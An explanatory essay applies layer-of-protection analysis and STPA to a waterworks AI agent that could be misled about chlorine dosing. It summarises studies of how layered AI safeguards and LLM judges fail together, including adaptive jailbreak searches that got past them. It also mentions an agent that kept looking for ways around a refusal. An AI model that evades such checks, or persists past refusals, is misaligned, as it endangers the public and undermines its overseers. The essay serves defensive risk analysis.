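Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) takes one event that could start an accident, such as a stuck valve, and one harmful outcome. As AIChE's *LOPA*, a short guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, explains, engineers make order-of-magnitude estimates of how often the event happens and how often each protection fails. They then compare the result with the risk the company is willing to tolerate. The calculation is a multiplication:

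```
accidents per year = initiating events per year
                     × chance that layer 1 fails
                     × chance that layer 2 fails × ...
```

Suppose forgers try ten times a year to cause a dangerous chlorine dose by lying to the town's agent about the strength of a delivery. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Layer | How it stops the attempt | Chance that it fails |
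|---|---|---|
| Sender check | The mail system rejects a message the supplier did not send | 0.2 |
| Drum rule | Software refuses a dose that does not fit the strength an employee read from the drums | 0.1 |
| Operator | The operator notices that the dose is wrong and refuses it | 0.3 |
| Second chlorine meter | The meter cuts power to the dosing pump | 0.01 |

Multiplying gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.0006 harmful events a year, or about one in 1,700 years.

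Such a low figure deserves suspicion. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what Britain's safety regulators found when they reviewed LOPA studies of fuel tanks after the 2005 Buncefield accident, in which a petrol tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. A protection counts as a layer only if it addresses the specific hazard, works independently of the others, is dependable and can be tested. Many studies did not meet these criteria. In one, a second operator checked the first one's tank reading. The study claimed an error rate of one in 1,000 for each operator and multiplied the two to get a joint rate of one in a million. But people who work together tend to make related mistakes, so a second check may add little. One engineer could not say where the company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them.

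### When layers fail together

The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one layer doesn't make the failure of another more likely. Suppose an intruder breaks into the chlorine supplier's office and changes the recorded strength of a batch. The supplier then sends a genuine email and prints drum labels with the same false figure. The email passes the sender check, the employee copies the false figure from the drum, and the operator sees two numbers that agree. If this happens in 5% of attempts, only the second chlorine meter protects the town in those cases:

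```
shared weakness:   10 × 0.05 × 0.01                     = 0.0050
other attempts:    10 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.01   = 0.0006
total:                                                    0.0056 a year
```

The risk is now about nine times higher, at roughly one harmful event every 180 years. The shared weakness also changes which improvement is most worthwhile. Halving the operator's misses would lower the total risk by only 5%, while halving the shared weakness would lower it by 45%. The town would therefore gain more from testing the strength of the chlorine than from adding a second reviewer who reads the same label.

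A weakness that defeated all four layers in one attempt in 1,000 would add 0.01 events a year, more than everything else combined. A network link between the control system and the safety system can create such a weakness. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) point out in *Cyber LOPA* that engineers often connect these otherwise separate systems to exchange data. An intruder who controls one can use the link to attack the other.

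Tantawy and colleagues use the example of a chemical reactor that could overflow. Conventional LOPA required a safety system that fails no more than once in 113 demands. They then assumed a 0.3% chance that an attacker breaks into the safety system directly, and a 4.3% chance that an attacker who has taken over the control system crosses the link to the safety system. The requirement tightened to no more than one failure in 500 demands. If the chance of a direct break-in exceeded about 0.7%, no safety system could meet the target, however reliable its parts were. Their figures also imply that an attacker would compromise both systems about 16 times as often as you would expect from multiplying the two separate rates. Removing the link makes the multiplication valid again for attacks that would have crossed it. This is a good reason to wire the town's second chlorine meter straight to the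 pump's power supply.

### Tests of several layers at once

Two studies from 2026 measured how often layers of software fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran five automatic checks on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges.

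| Combination | Missed separately | Predicted joint misses | Measured joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts these results into the number of fully independent layers that would perform equally well. The two models together were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the rules combined with one model to about 2.1. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. A utility that already uses one AI reviewer should therefore probably add a check that works differently, such as the drum rule, before adding a second AI reviewer.

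The sample behind this result was too small to establish that the rules and the models fail independently, and nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks. On risky code snippets from another research team, every check missed most cases, and the rules paired with a model came only about halfway to independence. A layer can also fail independently of the others and still miss many dangerous actions. The rules missed 53% of those in an area they were not written for, mainly cloud services and software deployment. Adding rules for that area cut these misses by a fifth, but the new rules caught none of the actions that three of the models had all missed.

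In the table, an action counts as stopped if a check refers it to a person. Yang had no data on what that person would do, and counting referrals as misses reversed five of the study's conclusions.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did use attacks that adapt. They put seven safeguards around an older open-weight chatbot and had software search for prompts that would get it to comply with harmful requests. With six of the safeguards in place, 57% of the harmful requests succeeded. The rate predicted from tests of each safeguard alone was 47%, even after allowing for requests that defeat every safeguard. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so the other five together added little protection.

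The seventh safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers, provided nearly all the protection. It let through 3% of attacks on its own, compared with 2% for the full set, but 19% when a different attack method was used. The full set also refused 83% of harmless requests, although tests of the individual safeguards had predicted 60%. Staff at a waterworks with that many false refusals would soon look for ways round the checks. The chatbot dates from 2023 and had no tools, so these percentages do not carry over to a current agent, but they show that tests of a system's parts can be a poor guide to how the combined system will perform.

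### Why attackers strain the calculation

LOPA treats the number of initiating events as a fact about the plant, which engineers can estimate from years of records, but attackers decide how often and where to try. If forged emails keep failing, they may turn to the contractor's forgotten modem, where the second chlorine meter is the only protection. Ten competent attempts a year that way would cause 0.1 harmful events a year, about 18 times the estimate for the email path, even though every layer on the email path still works. The easiest path may also be one that nobody has defended. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) sorts attacks on agents into 28 categories and finds no published defence for seven of them.

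Attackers also retry and learn from the results. A forger who finds a message that passes the sender check can use the same trick again, so that layer's chance of failing rises from 0.2 to nearly 1. AI also makes repeated attempts easier. With 1,000 attempts a year instead of ten, the estimate rises from 0.0056 events a year to 0.56, or more than one every two years.

An AI system that exceeds its task with no attacker involved can resemble either faulty equipment or an attacker. If the town's agent occasionally misreads a maintenance ticket, it behaves like faulty equipment, and the utility can measure how often that happens. An agent that keeps looking for a way around a refusal, as OpenAI's did in July, behaves more like an attacker.

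LOPA remains useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions and for finding the assumption that matters most. The figure of 0.0056 should not go into a report to the town council as a forecast.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

For AI agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and its security extension, STPA-Sec. They regard analysis of individual components as insufficient because risks often come from the way components interact. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* starts from the premise that an accident can happen even when no component has failed. Engineers may find this unfamiliar. Slides by Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan (2019) quote MIT professor S. Madnick's complaint that engineers are "trained to think in terms of the statistical independence of events".

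STPA describes a plant as a hierarchy of controllers that send commands down and receive feedback. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps. The team names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, draws the control structure, looks for commands that could be unsafe, works out why each might occur, and writes requirements to prevent them. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) adapts the method to attacks. In this version, the team considers deliberate causes as well as accidental ones, and concentrates on the dangerous states a system must not enter rather than on threats as the immediate cause of a loss.

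At the waterworks, the loss to prevent is illness, and the hazards are too much or too little chlorine. The supplier informs the agent, the agent advises the operator, the operator sets the programmable logic controller (PLC), the PLC runs the dosing pump, and meters send back readings. The team then asks how each command could be unsafe.

| Problem with the command | Example | Possible causes | Requirement |
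|---|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when they should not | The operator triples the dose for chlorine of normal strength | Forged email, wrong label | Test the chlorine before any large change |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The dose stays the same after a weak delivery | Deleted email, agent out of service | Review the dose before connecting new drums |
| It comes too early or too late | A lower dose starts on Wednesday, but the stronger chlorine arrives on Thursday | Early approval, late lorry | Apply the new dose only when an employee connects the new drums |
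| It lasts too long | The cut-off keeps the dosing pump stopped while the main pumps send out untreated water | Faulty meter, intruder who triggers the cut-off | Have the cut-off alert an employee, who decides whether to stop the main pumps |

In the Wednesday example, the town drinks water with too little chlorine overnight even though the supplier gave truthful information, the agent calculated correctly, the operator approved a suitable dose and the PLC followed its instructions. The LOPA calculation would not have revealed this because it covered only an overdose, and the second meter acts only when chlorine is too high.

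The requirement for that case also shows that STPA can produce safeguards against all three routes to harm. If the PLC accepts a new dose only after someone turns a switch beside the drums, the rule applies to a misled agent, an overreaching agent and any intruder at the operator's screen who cannot reprogram the PLC.

STPA has its own weaknesses. Its results depend on the team, which can overlook a command or a cause. It examines worst cases without estimating how likely they are, so the town can't use it to decide whether to pay for the switch or a network gateway first. Experience with using STPA on advanced AI is also limited, though *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it there. The town could sensibly use STPA first to find the dangerous paths, then rough LOPA-style estimates to compare ways of closing them.

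### The limit on the total benefit

Even a perfectly protected agent leaves the other routes open. Expected harm is the damage each possible event would do multiplied by its probability, added up over all events. Let s be the share of expected harm that runs through the operator's own AI, whether an attacker has subverted it or it has exceeded its task. If the measures remove a fraction r of that part, then:

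```
reduction in total harm = s × r
```

With s = 0.2 and r = 0.9, total harm falls by 18%. Perfect measures could not remove more than 20%.

Because of this limit, the shared weakness has little effect on the overall benefit. In the example, there are 0.1 harmful events a year with the second chlorine meter alone. Adding the three earlier layers cuts that by 99.4% if they fail independently and by 94.4% if they share a weakness. If s is 0.2, total harm falls by 19.9% with independent failures and by 18.9% with the shared weakness. A ninefold error in the accident rate therefore changes the overall benefit by one percentage point. If s is 0.05 instead of 0.2, the benefit drops below 5%.

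The benefit will be smaller than s × r if attackers who fail against the AI succeed elsewhere. If half of the prevented harm occurred by another route instead, the 18% would shrink to 9%. However, the limit applies only to measures that act on the operator's AI. Removing exposed modems, replacing default passwords and fitting independent cut-offs also reduce harm from other routes. If they halved that harm, they would take another 40% off the total, more than twice the reduction from the AI measures.

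The share also changes over time. The next table uses illustrative figures, starting with 100 units of expected annual harm before any AI measures and again setting r at 0.9.

| Situation | Harm through the operator's AI | Harm by other routes | s | Reduction from AI measures | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 80 | 20% | 18% | 82 |
| Operator gives AI control of more equipment | 100 | 80 | 56% | 50% | 90 |
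| Utility closes exposed connections | 20 | 20 | 50% | 45% | 22 |
| Attackers' own AI doubles the other harm | 20 | 160 | 11% | 10% | 162 |

As operators adopt more AI, the measures remove a larger share of the harm, but the plant can still end up less safe than before. In the second row, the measures prevent half of all harm, but more harm remains than at the starting point. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 50% reduction, but the utility should compare the last column with the harm it would face without giving the AI that control.

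### What evidence could settle the share

The recent attacks on American waterworks and French shops went through exposed devices, and nothing in the published accounts indicates that an operator's AI was involved. That suggests s is low at present, though the attackers' way into the British power plant is still unknown. But s also depends on how much harm each incident does, so counting incidents is not enough. Suppose 95 of 100 incidents bypass the operator's AI and cost £10,000 each, while five go through it and cost £1 million each. Those five would account for 84% of the harm.

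Incident reports would be more useful if they always recorded whether the operator's AI had read, proposed or carried out anything during the incident. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend investigating incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a companion to STPA, and it could supply this information. Near misses, such as a harmful proposal that the operator refused, also matter because serious accidents are rare. The agencies say that threat intelligence about agents is still developing, and that industry reports concentrate on misuse of AI platforms. An attack through an operator's agent could therefore go unrecognised.

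Utilities could also hire testers to attack a plant by any route they choose, and record how often the testers go through the AI. This would show which route those testers find easiest, but not how often real attackers try it or how much damage they would do. An inventory of what each AI system can change would at least give an upper bound on the damage. An agent that can only write maintenance summaries contributes little to s, however often attackers fool it.

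Several of the numbers in these calculations do not seem to exist in dependable form. One is the yearly rate of serious attempts against operators' AI. Tantawy and colleagues accept that nobody can accurately estimate the rate of attacks from outside, and that there is no agreed data on how often individual steps of an attack succeed. They based their own figures on a vulnerability database and their experience of testing the equipment. The official assessments that GAO reviewed don't provide s either, because none measured both likelihood and damage.

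Another missing number is how often a complete set of protections, from the agent's permissions to the operator and the physical cut-off, would all fail together against an attacker who adapts. Yang's test had no adaptive attacker or human reviewer, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's had an adaptive attacker but no agent, operator or plant.

The town could measure part of this by staging false deliveries with the dosing pump disconnected. In the example, the first three layers together fail in 0.6% of attempts if they are independent and in 5.6% with the shared weakness. Thirty staged attempts would have about an 82% chance of exposing at least one failure at the higher rate, if the testers sometimes falsify the drum labels as well as the email. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.6% would take about 500 attempts without a failure, equal to more than ten years of dose changes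 for a utility that makes 48 a year.
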